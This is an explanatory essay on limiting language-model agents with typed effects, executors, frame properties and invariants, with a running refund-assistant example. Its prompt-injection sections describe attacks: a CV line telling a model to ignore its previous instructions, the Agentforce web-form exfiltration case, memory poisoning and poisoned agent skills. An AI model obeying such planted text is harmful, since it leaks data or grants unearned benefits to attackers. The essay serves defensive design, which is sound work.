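# Typed effects that limit a language model agent to declared changes of state

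## How a language model's output changes a system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. It cannot by itself send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice. Other software must read the model's text and act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and pass back the result.

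State is the data that a system keeps from one step to the next, such as the rows of a customer database, the files in a project folder or the balance of an account. A state variable is one named piece of that data, and a mutation is a change to it. For example, setting an account's balance to zero is a mutation, but reading the balance is not.

Suppose an online shop runs a refund assistant, and a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The shop's application combines the developer's instructions, the customer's message and perhaps the order record into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns text. The application parses that text, picking out the parts it has code for, and runs the code those parts select. The shop's records change only when that code runs. If the model writes "I have refunded you in full" and the application has no code to handle that sentence, the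 customer is wrongly told they have a refund, and the balance does not change.

An agent is a system that repeats this cycle until a task is done. Together AI's *Function calling and tool use* describes an agent fixing a failing software test. The model requests the source file and the test file, and the application returns their contents. The model then requests a test run, and the application returns the error. Next, the model requests an edit, and the application applies it. After another test run, the model writes a summary for the user. Each result becomes part of the text the model receives in the next round, so anything an agent reads can influence its later requests.

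### Three ways for code to act on the output

The most permissive arrangement runs the model's output as a program. The application passes the text to a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or to a programming language's interpreter. Many coding agents work this way. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the person using them. The model's text therefore determines which operations run, in what order and on what data, within the limits of that person's account. The application can inspect a command before it starts, but once the command launches another process, the application can no longer see or control that process. NVIDIA's security testers warn that attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

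A language model can run a program without being given control of the whole machine. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript that can call tools the developer has made available to such programs. For some tools, the developer can require the program to pause until a person approves the call.

A tool call leaves less to the model. The developer writes a function and supplies the model with its name, a description and a list of the arguments it takes. The model's output names the function and gives values for the arguments, and the application runs the function with those values. The weather lookup in OpenAI's *Function calling* takes a location, which can be any text, and a unit, which must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The developer states such rules in a JSON schema. (JSON is a common text format for named fields and their values, and a schema lists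 which fields must appear and what type of value each one holds.)

When a model calls functions, its output determines whether a call happens, which function is called and what the arguments are. The developer determines what the function does, and can further limit the model's control by removing arguments. In OpenAI's example of a refund, if the application already has the order number, the developer should define a refund function with no parameters and let code fill in the number. The model can still trigger a refund that nobody is owed, but it can't redirect the refund to a different order.

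In the third arrangement, the model fills in a form and code copies the values into state variables. This relies on structured output, which has to match a schema. In OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday becomes a record with an event name, a date and a list of participants. OpenAI guarantees the shape of the record except in cases such as a refusal or an answer that reaches the length limit. The refund assistant could use the same feature to produce a short summary and a case status from a fixed list, and the shop's code would write both into the case record. The developer has already decided which variables change and how, so the model supplies only the values.

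A schema constrains only the form of an output, so it allows the status "approved" whether or not the parcel arrived. The consequences also depend on what reads the variable afterwards. If a nightly program pays out every case with the status "approved", setting that status causes a payment.

For similar reasons, the three arrangements are only a rough guide to how much power a model has. Anthropic publishes a ready-made tool for running shell commands. Its use is formally a tool call, but the argument can be any command, so in practice it belongs with the first arrangement. It also matters whose code runs the operation. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's application usually learns of the request after the operation has finished, when a check inside the application would be too late.

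### Prompt injection

A model can produce a bad request by mistake or because somebody wanted it to. Prompt injection is text from a user or a document that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has influenced a system they had no access to.

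Security researchers call this indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction into the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an indirect attacker only needs to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record.

An attacker can plant instructions in a system well before an agent acts on them. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw of this kind in Agentforce, an agent platform made by the business software company Salesforce. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, an attacker could write instructions into the description field of a public web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that enquiry. The agent then carried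 out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, and sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

An attack can also persist through stored state. Some assistants keep a memory, a store of notes that the application feeds back to the model in later conversations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that an ordinary injection typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, but an agent may act on a false memory weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. He adds that so far mostly researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning, and attackers do not yet use it widely.

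### Why a written instruction is not an enforced limit

Developers can use a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation, to tell the model what not to do. The shop's developer could add "never refund more than 100 dollars" to it, but the model receives this instruction as text, along with the customer's message and any document that the agent has read. David C argues that a model has no internal division between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.

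Older software had a related problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into misusing its own. In his view, designers should assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools.

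Training makes models much more resistant to prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey* includes results in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time against commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Newer models do far better. OpenAI trained a version of its small model GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions by their source, and its score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Opus 5 model, released in July, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's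 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom worked and that attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.

These frequencies were measured on particular sets of attacks. The defences make an injection less likely to succeed but don't rule out any output. If the 2% figure carried over to real use, one persistent attacker in fifty would still get through, and what happened next would depend on the tools the agent could use. By contrast, a line of code that rejects any refund over 100 gives the same result however persuasive the text that led to the request. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, draw the same distinction in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They write that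 prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", so the controls have to sit outside the model.

Few recorded incidents involve prompt injection, so one could argue that the danger is mostly hypothetical. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's admission that it would fall outside the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had not tried very hard yet.

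There are signs that attackers are trying this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined about 542,000 open-source components between July and October 2026. Some were agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. Of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and none ran malicious code on installation. Their makers did not need such code because the agent already had the permissions they wanted.

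Enforced limits also protect against mistakes that no attacker caused. OWASP's list includes excessive agency, the risk that a system acts harmfully on output that is merely unexpected or ambiguous. Practitioners moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. A model that misreads an order and requests a refund of 1,000 dollars instead of 10 does the same damage as one that an attacker has fooled, and checking the amount against the 100-dollar limit stops both.

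### Existing kinds of enforced limit

Computer security had several ways of confining untrusted programs long before language models, and developers now apply them to agents.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach and which system calls (requests to the operating system) it can make. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block coding agents from connecting to arbitrary network addresses and from writing to files outside the project folder.

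Least privilege is the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task needs. In O'Reilly's example, an agent that only summarises documents should not hold a credential that lets it move money.

A capability is a reference that cannot be forged and whose possession is itself the permission to use a resource. A program that holds a capability for one file can use that file, and it has no way to make up a reference to another. (Writers on AI also use "capability" for what a model is able to do, which is a different sense of the word.)

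Information-flow control labels data by its origin or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. For example, a system could label everything from an incoming email as untrusted and refuse to use any value with that label as the recipient of a payment.

Typed effects, which are declared kinds of change to named state variables, belong with these mechanisms because ordinary code enforces them whatever text the model produces. To address prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. For a designer who accepts that assumption, what a wrong or hostile output can still change matters more than how often the model behaves well.

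## What it means to declare a typed effect

A developer limits a model with typed effects by listing them in a declaration before the model runs. When the model's output contains a proposed change, ordinary code called the executor applies the change if it matches an entry in the declaration and refuses it otherwise.

"Typed effect" is not an established term, and it has no single founding paper. People who build such systems speak of effects, deltas, commands, slots, contracts or capabilities, and they don't all mean quite the same thing. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a contract consisting of a condition that must hold before the call, a condition on the result, and an update to a typed store of state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) comes closest to the term with "effect-typed tools". Each tool carries a label (pure, read, write or destructive),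 a flag for whether a repeated call changes anything further, and patterns for the resources it reads and writes. These labels classify whole tools, whereas a typed effect concerns a single variable and also limits its value.

### The parts of a typed effect

Every typed effect specifies a state variable, an operation, and the type and range of the value. The usual operations are set (replace the value), add (increase a number), append (put an item at the end of a list) and delete. The same range can impose very different limits under different operations. For example, twenty outputs can add 2,000 dollars to a balance if the effect allows *adding* up to 100 dollars, but no number of outputs can raise the balance above 100 dollars if the effect only allows *setting* it to at most that amount.

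A typed effect can also include a precondition, which must be true of the state before the change, and an actor, which is the person or component allowed to make the change. For example, a shop might allow a refund only while the case is open, or let only a human employee close a case.

The refund assistant from the previous section needs three typed effects:

| State variable | Operation | Allowed values |
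|---|---|---|
| `case_status` | set | open, waiting or closed |
| `refund_amount` | set | a whole number of cents from 0 to 10,000 (100 dollars) |
| `customer_note` | set | text of at most 300 characters |

The shop also keeps a variable `customer_tier`, which records whether a customer is standard or gold, but the declaration has no entry for it. The write set is the set of variables with at least one entry, so here it contains `case_status`, `refund_amount` and `customer_note`.

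### How an output changes the state

Write $s(x)$ for the value of variable $x$ before the executor handles an output, and $s'(x)$ for its value afterwards. If every change in the output matches the declaration, the new state is the old state with those changes applied and nothing else. If any change fails to match, the shop's executor refuses the whole output and the state stays as it was. (A designer could instead apply the valid changes and drop the rest, but then a customer might receive a note promising a refund that the executor had refused.)

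Let $W$ be the write set. The frame property is the guarantee that

$$s'(x) = s(x) \quad \text{for every variable } x \notin W.$$

The executor never applies a change to a variable outside $W$, because such a change matches no entry. This holds for every output, including one that an attacker wrote. It also holds over long tasks, because if no single output can change `customer_tier`, no sequence of outputs can.

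The frame property covers only changes that the model's output causes through the executor, so an employee can still promote a customer to gold. It doesn't protect variables inside the write set, which are protected only by the operation, the range and any precondition.

Suppose a case is open, the refund is 0, the note is empty and the customer's tier is standard. The customer reports a missing parcel that cost 42 dollars. The model proposes to set `case_status` to waiting, `refund_amount` to 4,200 and `customer_note` to "Parcel reported missing." All three changes match the declaration, so the executor applies them, and the tier stays standard.

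Now suppose the customer's message contains a prompt injection, and the model proposes to set `customer_tier` to gold. The executor finds no entry for that variable and rejects the change. A misspelled name, such as `refund_ammount`, fails for the same reason. If the model proposes to set `refund_amount` to the text "42 dollars", the variable is right but the value has the wrong type. If it proposes 15,000, the value is a whole number, as required, but exceeds the limit of 10,000. In each case the state doesn't change.

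If a model uses the wrong unit and sets the amount to 42, the value passes every check and the record shows a refund of 42 cents.

### Effect systems

Programming-language researchers worked out much of this in the 1980s. An ordinary type describes the value a piece of code returns. A function that takes an integer and returns an integer might also overwrite a file, and its type would look the same. Wadler and Thiemann, in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, credit David Gifford and John Lucassen with proposing a second label, the effect, which sets an upper bound on what else the code may do. Java has a simple version of this, in which each method lists the exceptions (errors) it might raise.

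*Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (Gifford and Lucassen, 1986) used a small, fixed set of effect classes. Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), made effects much more precise by giving each one a sort (allocating, reading or writing memory) and an extent, the part of memory involved.

The aim was to make programs faster. Two pieces of code can safely run in either order, or at the same time, if neither writes to memory that the other reads or writes. Earlier compilers tried to work this out by tracing which procedure calls which, but they could only approximate the answer when a program passed procedures around as data. Lucassen instead had programmers declare the effect of each procedure and had the compiler verify the declaration. Typed effects for language models use the same approach, because nobody can reliably predict which changes a model will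 request, but it is easy to check a request against a list of declared changes.

The thesis also contains a precursor of the frame property. Lucassen proves that a well-formed program writes only to locations within the extent named in its effect. The effect is an upper bound on these writes, so if a program chooses between two branches, its effect has to cover both. A write set is also an upper bound, since the model may leave any listed variable unchanged.

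Declaring effects by variable name is risky when two names can refer to the same memory location. Partly because of this problem, called aliasing, Lucassen's thesis rejects names as a way to express an effect's extent. It uses regions instead, which are sets of memory locations that the programmer defines. An agent's state variables are usually unique keys in a record, so names are good enough. But if the shop also had a `profile` variable that contained the customer's tier, an effect on `profile` would let the model change the tier without the declaration showing it.

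Most early effect systems were designed for the compiler to use, but Tate and Leijen (2010) designed one for the programmer to read. *Koka* (Leijen, 2013) describes a full language built on the idea. In Koka, a function that squares an integer has the type `int → total int`, where "total" means that it has no side effects. If the programmer adds a line that prints the number, the compiler changes the type to `int → io int`. The type therefore shows whether the function does more than compute a result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses types of this kind to restrict code that an agent writes.

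Kovalenko and Redchych trace their tool labels back to this research, and specifically to Lucassen and Gifford's *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988).

### Handlers

Algebraic effects and handlers are a later idea from programming-language theory. A program requests an operation and pauses. A separate piece of code, the handler, determines what the request does, then either resumes the program with a result or stops it. In a language model agent, the model makes the request and the executor acts as the handler.

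*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) applies handlers directly to language models. Its system, Nightjar, lets a programmer write a prompt inside a Python program and give the model access to the program's variables. In the formal design, the model can request `Assign(x, v)`, which sets variable `x` to value `v`, only if `x` is in a declared set of writable variables. A second set lists the variables the model may read, and a third lists the points in the program it may jump to.

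The best-performing version of Nightjar gives up much of this control. It replaces the requests to read and assign variables with requests to run Python code, which can do far more than assign a named variable. On 25 test programs with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the average pass rate rose from 60% to 85%, and the average running time fell from 56 seconds to 26. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Nightjar's safety mechanisms are incomplete.

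So narrow requests can reduce accuracy, but I expect a much smaller loss for something like the refund assistant. The strict version lost accuracy on tasks that need Python-specific features, such as functions stored as data, and a case record needs none of them.

### Frame conditions and planning

The frame property takes its name from a problem in logic. Suppose a specification requires a procedure to close a customer's case. A procedure that closes the case and also deletes the customer's account meets that requirement. To rule this out, the specification would have to add that the account stays the same, that the address stays the same, and so on for everything else in the system. AI researchers called this the frame problem, and Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) brought the name into software engineering in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*.

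The usual solution is a frame condition, often written as a "modifies" clause. It lists what a procedure may change, and everything else must stay the same. The documentation for Katon, a language with a program verifier, expresses this as `x_post = x_pre` for every variable not on the list. Programmers still need such clauses for existing code, and *AutoFraming* (2026) uses language models to help produce them for C programs.

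OpenJML, a checker for Java programs, does not allow a method to assign to an unlisted location, even if the new value equals the old one. This rule is stricter than the formula. If a customer's tier is unlisted and already "standard", and the model sets it to "standard", then $s'(x) = s(x)$ still holds. It makes sense for the executor to refuse the assignment anyway, because it can then decide from the variable's name without comparing values.

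Dafny, another verification language, is more permissive and lets a method create new objects and modify them without listing them. That would be a bad rule for an agent that can create payment orders, since a new order can cost as much as an altered one. A declaration can avoid this by treating the list of orders as a state variable, so that creating an order requires an append effect.

AI planners describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, which are what will be different afterwards. *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write such descriptions for the actions in a text adventure game, and then write code that carries out the actions. To buy a ticket, for example, the player must be in the right place with money, and afterwards has the ticket but not the money. Each effect is one of four kinds: moving something,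 setting an attribute, creating an object or removing one.

A typed effect only has to be an upper bound on what an action will do, whereas a planning effect predicts what the action will do and has to be exact for the plan to work. The shop's declaration allows a refund of 0 or 42 dollars but not 150.

### Types, schemas, preconditions and permissions

Several other checks look similar to a typed effect, and a system can pass all of them while still changing something it shouldn't.

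A type describes what kind of value something is, so a value can change without changing type. The customer's tier, for example, is still text after it changes from standard to gold. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) presents a formal model of agents whose memory gives each key a type. Liu uses machine-checked proofs to show that existing keys keep their types as the agent runs. The theorem does not limit which keys the agent changes, and Liu leaves an effect system as an extension.

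An output schema describes the shape of the model's text. The shop's schema could include the same 10,000-cent limit as its declaration, and a developer might well generate one from the other. But the schema doesn't constrain what the application does after parsing the text. If the model returns the status "closed", which matches the schema, the code that receives it might close the case and also reset the refund to zero.

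A precondition determines when a change may happen. For example, a rule that refunds require an open case doesn't limit the refund amount or prevent changes to the customer's tier.

A tool permission determines whether a model may call a function such as `update_case`, but not which variables the function writes. Kovalenko and Redchych specify this with resource patterns. They declare, for example, that their calendar tool `update_event` reads and writes only the event whose identifier appears in the call. With such declarations, ordinary code can check a record of an agent's calls for some kinds of unsafe behaviour, without a person or another model to judge it. In one set of tests, their checker found 94 cases in which a small model deleted something or sent a message without the user's confirmation. The checker found these cases by replaying the calls afterwards, whereas an executor would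 have to stop such calls before they ran.

### A tool that changes more than its arguments show

Suppose the shop gives the model a tool, `set_refund(amount)`, whose schema accepts only a whole number of cents from 0 to 10,000. The function also promotes the customer to gold if the refund is more than 5,000 cents. The model requests a refund of 6,000 cents. The argument is valid and the model has permission to call the tool, but the call also changes `customer_tier`. The declaration has no entry for that variable, so the frame property does not hold for this system.

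Real tools also make hidden changes. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models call tools. The functions' descriptions cover arguments and return values, but none mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays. The function `get_flight_cost` looks like a lookup, but it also stores a price quote that `book_flight` later uses. The function `cd`, which moves to another folder, changes only a hidden variable that the leaderboard's checker ignores.

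Whether a stored price quote should count as a change of state is debatable. In Koka, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with two internal variables counts as having no side effects, because nothing outside the function can observe those variables. By the same rule, storing the price quote is a side effect, because the quote outlasts the call and another function reads it. Kovalenko and Redchych exclude it from their comparison of states, which is reasonable for scoring how models behave. But I think a declaration meant to withstand an attacker should include it, because whoever triggers the lookup may influence the later booking. An example in *ToolGate* does this in a similar case. Its tool for listing files only reads the folder, but the contract also declares that the system stores the result under the key `last_ls`.

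The simplest way to fix the refund tool is to remove it and have the executor write 6,000 into `refund_amount` itself, so the goodwill rule never runs. If a tool has to run its own code, the developer must make the declaration and the code match, either by removing the rule or by adding `customer_tier` to the write set. *PACE* (2026) reports a similar limit in its system for controlling agents' tool calls. The system's checks refuse an undefined operation or argument, but they don't detect a hidden read inside a tool whose schema is otherwise correct.

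Telling the model about effects doesn't seem to help much. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" to the function descriptions and found no measurable change in any of the eight models they tested.

Developers can look for hidden changes by running a tool and comparing the state before and after. Kovalenko and Redchych did this with 5,188 recorded runs and 2,041 successful test calls, and classified 79 of the 128 functions as reads and 49 as writes. This method can prove that a function writes to a variable, but not that it never does. If every test of `set_refund` used an amount below 50 dollars, the tool would appear to change only the refund.

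## Checking each proposed change before it is applied

A tool that runs its own code can change more than its arguments show. Many recent systems avoid this by not letting tools write state. The model returns a list of proposed changes as data. The executor, which is the only code that can write state, then checks the changes, applies or refuses them, and records what it did.

### One turn of a game

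*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a role-playing game that checks each proposed change before applying it. The game stores its world in JSON files, including the towns, the characters and the player's position. A language model acts as the game master. Each turn has four stages, called Plan, Diff, Validate and Apply.

Suppose the player walks from the town square into a tavern. In the Plan stage, the system adds the state relevant to this turn, including a nearby barkeep and guard, to the model's prompt. In the Diff stage, the model returns a short narration and a list of changes, each with a path, an operation and a value. This turn needs only one change, with the path `player.position`, the operation `set` and the value `rusty_anchor_tavern`.

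In the Validate stage, each change $\delta$ has to pass three tests:

$$\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \land \text{PermOK}(\delta, c) \land \text{RuleOK}(\delta, R)$$

SchemaOK requires the change to fit the JSON schema. PermOK requires it to lie within $c$, the permissions of whoever proposed it. RuleOK requires it to obey $R$, the rules of the game. The move to the tavern passes all three checks because the schema allows positions to be set, players may change their own position, and anyone can walk into a public tavern. In the Apply stage, the system updates the file and logs the applied change, along with hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) of the world before and after.

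These tests cover most of what a typed effect specifies. The path identifies the state variable, the schema gives its type and range, and the rules can include preconditions. The write set comes from the permissions, which list the paths each actor may read and write. The system denies everything else by default. If a developer forgets an entry, the game refuses a legitimate change, which is annoying but safe. No stage checks the narration, so it can contradict the files.

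There is little evidence that this makes the game better. About five people tested it informally over three months, and Huang and colleagues picked 15 incidents from the play history to illustrate how it works. They also ran a small comparison with simpler designs, but the judge model's scores varied too much for them to report an effect size.

### Dropping one change or refusing them all

The shop's executor refuses a whole proposal if any change in it is invalid. *Orchestrated Reality* treats such a proposal differently, and gives this formula for the next state:

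$$s_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(s_t, \{\delta_i : \text{Valid}(\delta_i)\})$$

The set in braces contains only the changes that passed, so the system applies those and drops the rest. The paper calls this commit atomic, meaning only that the surviving changes take effect together or not at all, even if the disk fails halfway through. A valid change is still applied when the change it was paired with is invalid.

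Applying each valid change separately is dangerous when changes depend on each other. Suppose account A holds 100 dollars and account B holds 20. A model proposes a 50-dollar transfer as two changes, subtracting 50 from A and adding 50 to B. The debit is valid, but the credit fails because the model misspelled the name of account B.

| Commit rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 100 | 20 | 120 |
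| Apply the valid changes | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Refuse the whole proposal | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Stop at the first failure, debit listed first | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Stop at the first failure, credit listed first | 100 | 20 | 120 |

If the executor rejects only the invalid change, it commits the debit alone and 50 dollars are lost. *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (Abebayew, 2025) uses the all-or-nothing rule for a coding agent, so the state either becomes the result of a valid proposal or stays unchanged.

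The last two rows show a rule that is easy to write by accident, which is to apply changes in order until one fails and keep those already applied. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that follows this rule. It gets a stuck interactive story moving again by applying a planned sequence of events, and it stops if an event's preconditions fail. That is reasonable for a story, but with money the outcome would depend on the order in which the model happened to list the changes.

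Filtering out only the disallowed changes makes sense when the changes are independent. If a player walks into a tavern and also tries to pick up a sword they aren't allowed to have, the game can let them in without giving them the sword. For records that have to agree with each other, it is a better default to refuse the whole proposal if any change in it is disallowed. The model then has to try again, but the executor can make the next attempt more likely to succeed by returning the reason for the refusal.

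A third option is to make the transfer a single operation, so that the model supplies two accounts and an amount and cannot request the debit without the credit. *LoopSkill* (2026), which controls the workflow of coding agents, accepts only named operations such as `PREPARE_ROUTE`, each with its own validator.

### Testing the result on a copy

The debit in the transfer is valid by itself, so the executor has to check the state that the whole proposal would produce to detect the problem.

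In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a team of language model workers shares one JSON document, and an executor tests each worker's proposed edits on a temporary copy. The executor accepts a proposal only if its format is correct, the worker is allowed to write to every path in it, the edits apply without error, the resulting document fits the schema, and the invariants hold. If any test fails, the shared document stays the same and the log records the reason, which the worker may see the next time it runs.

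Even checking which paths a proposal writes to can go wrong. PatchBoard and several similar systems use JSON Patch, a standard format for listing edits to a JSON document. Its `move` operation takes a value from one path and puts it at another. Suppose the model in the refund assistant proposes to move `customer_tier` to `customer_note`. An executor that checks only destinations would accept the proposal, because `customer_note` is in the write set. But the move would also delete `customer_tier`, which is outside the write set, so the frame property would fail.

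*PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai and Cai, 2026) treats both the source and the destination of a `move` as writes. It also checks the source of every `copy`. Copying leaves the source unchanged, but it could put a private value that the model has never seen into a note that the customer will read. PatchBoard avoids most of these problems by allowing only three operations by default: adding a value, replacing one, and testing that a value is still what the worker expects.

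PatchBoard is weak at a different point, the start of each task, when a language model writes the schema and the permissions and ordinary code checks only that they are well formed. A prompt injection in the original request could therefore widen what the workers may write. All three story programs that Clerc and colleagues built go further and let the model invent new operations during an ordinary turn. The executor still checks the preconditions of these operations, but the model wrote those too, so the declared operations no longer limit what it can do.

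### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by 5,000. Database researchers call this write skew. A limit on each purchase doesn't prevent it, but an executor that checks the total can refuse the second purchase.

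The argument that this always works is a short induction. Let $I(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the invariant, and let $\hat{s}$ be the state that a proposal would produce. The executor follows the rule

$$s_{n+1} = \begin{cases} \hat{s} & \text{if } I(\hat{s}) \\ s_n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $I(s_n)$ is true. If the executor accepts the proposal, $I(s_{n+1})$ is true because the executor has just tested it. If the executor refuses, $I(s_{n+1})$ is true because the state has not changed. So if the starting state satisfies the invariant, every later state does too. This holds whatever the model proposes, even if the model is mistaken or entirely under an attacker's control.

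Sterling proves this for an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only its own part of the state and sends proposals to a "meta-agent", which, despite the name, is a fixed checking procedure. This procedure computes the state that the proposal would produce and checks the invariants in order. If one fails, it stops and leaves the state unchanged.

The proof models the system as a small formal language with a few rules for how a program can take a step. Sterling first shows that only one of these rules, the approval of a proposal, can change the state of the domain (such as a budget or a patient's record). The next lemma shows that the state after an approval satisfies every invariant. The theorem follows by induction on the number of steps.

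The procedure needs to test the state after the change. If it checked only the request and the old state, a bug in the code that carries out the request could still produce a bad state. For example, the refund tool secretly promotes customers to gold. An executor that runs the tool's update on a copy of the state could catch the promotion if some invariant mentions the customer's tier.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

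- The starting state satisfies the invariants.
- Nothing changes the state except through the approval rule, and the system handles proposals one at a time.
- The code that computes the new state always finishes and has no side effects. If it sent a real payment while working out the new balance, refusing the new balance wouldn't bring the money back.
- The invariants express what people actually want. The system will enforce a badly written rule just as strictly as a good one.

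Sterling also describes a version in which a human supervisor decides difficult cases. The supervisor can approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the guarantee then holds only if the supervisor's decisions preserve the invariants.

A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions. The central induction is short enough for a reader to check, though. It is harder to tell whether the theorem's assumptions hold in a real system. Sterling advises builders to add a separate monitoring layer because real software has bugs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any work gets done, since an executor that refused every proposal would satisfy it.

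Some useful rules compare the state before a change with the state after it, such as "a transfer must not change the total". Sterling's invariants take only the new state as input, so the system would have to store the expected total as another variable to enforce this rule. PatchBoard's invariants take the old state, the proposal and the new state, so they can express the rule directly.

### Proposals that arrive late or twice

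A model may take seconds or minutes to produce a proposal, and the state can change in the meantime. Sterling built Agentic Redux after encountering this problem in healthcare billing. Arizona's state insurance programme limits how many detailed drug tests it covers according to how long the patient has been abstinent. In Sterling's example, a patient named David has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, so he is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days. He has one on March 23. On March 26, a quick test detects opioids and his provider orders another detailed test. A billing agent using the old record would approve it. But the positive result has moved David to the strictest category, which allows one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay.

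The executor avoids this mistake if it checks the proposal against the current state. But an invariant can't catch every out-of-date proposal. If an employee has rewritten a customer's note while the model was working, the model's version may satisfy every invariant and still erase the employee's work. LoopSkill deals with this by putting a version number in every request to change the state, so that a request written for version 12 can't silently apply to version 13. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for automating research workflows, has a similar check, and its commit rule guarantees that an out-of-date proposal can't overwrite a newer state.

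A proposal can also arrive twice, for example because a program crashed before it received confirmation that the first attempt had succeeded. Setting a refund to 4,200 cents twice does no harm, but adding 4,200 cents to a balance twice pays the customer double. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which checks workflows written by AI, gives each proposal an identifying key. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the earlier result instead of applying the change again.

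### Verdicts and logs

Sometimes the executor has no good basis for accepting or refusing a proposal. In Agentic Redux, an invariant can send the proposal to a human, and Mnemosyne can also escalate it. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes a proposal that contradicts the evidence from one whose evidence is missing. The system applies neither, but the second may succeed later if somebody supplies the missing record.

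The log should include refusals as well as changes. Agentic Redux adds exactly one entry for each decision, and the entry for a refusal records the invariant that failed. A good log also lets an auditor rebuild the current state by replaying it from the starting state. *Traceable World State* (2026), a framework for robots, repeats its validation during this replay, so it can reject a log that is internally consistent but belongs to a different starting state.

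Checking takes little time compared with running a model. The checker by He and Yu took a median of 6.21 milliseconds on valid proposals when the data was already in memory.

### What the checks improve

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested PatchBoard with 200 bad proposals of each kind. It kept every malformed or unauthorised change out of the shared state, whereas a plain shared memory let in between 68% and 81% of them. However, PatchBoard accepted 43% of false claims, because a false statement can have the right type and go in the right place.

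PatchBoard also completed 84.6% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 61.6% and 30.8% for two other ways of organising agents. Part of this difference comes from a feature other than the checks, which is that PatchBoard shows each worker only the part of the state it needs. Removing that feature reduced success about as much as removing the structured proposals did.

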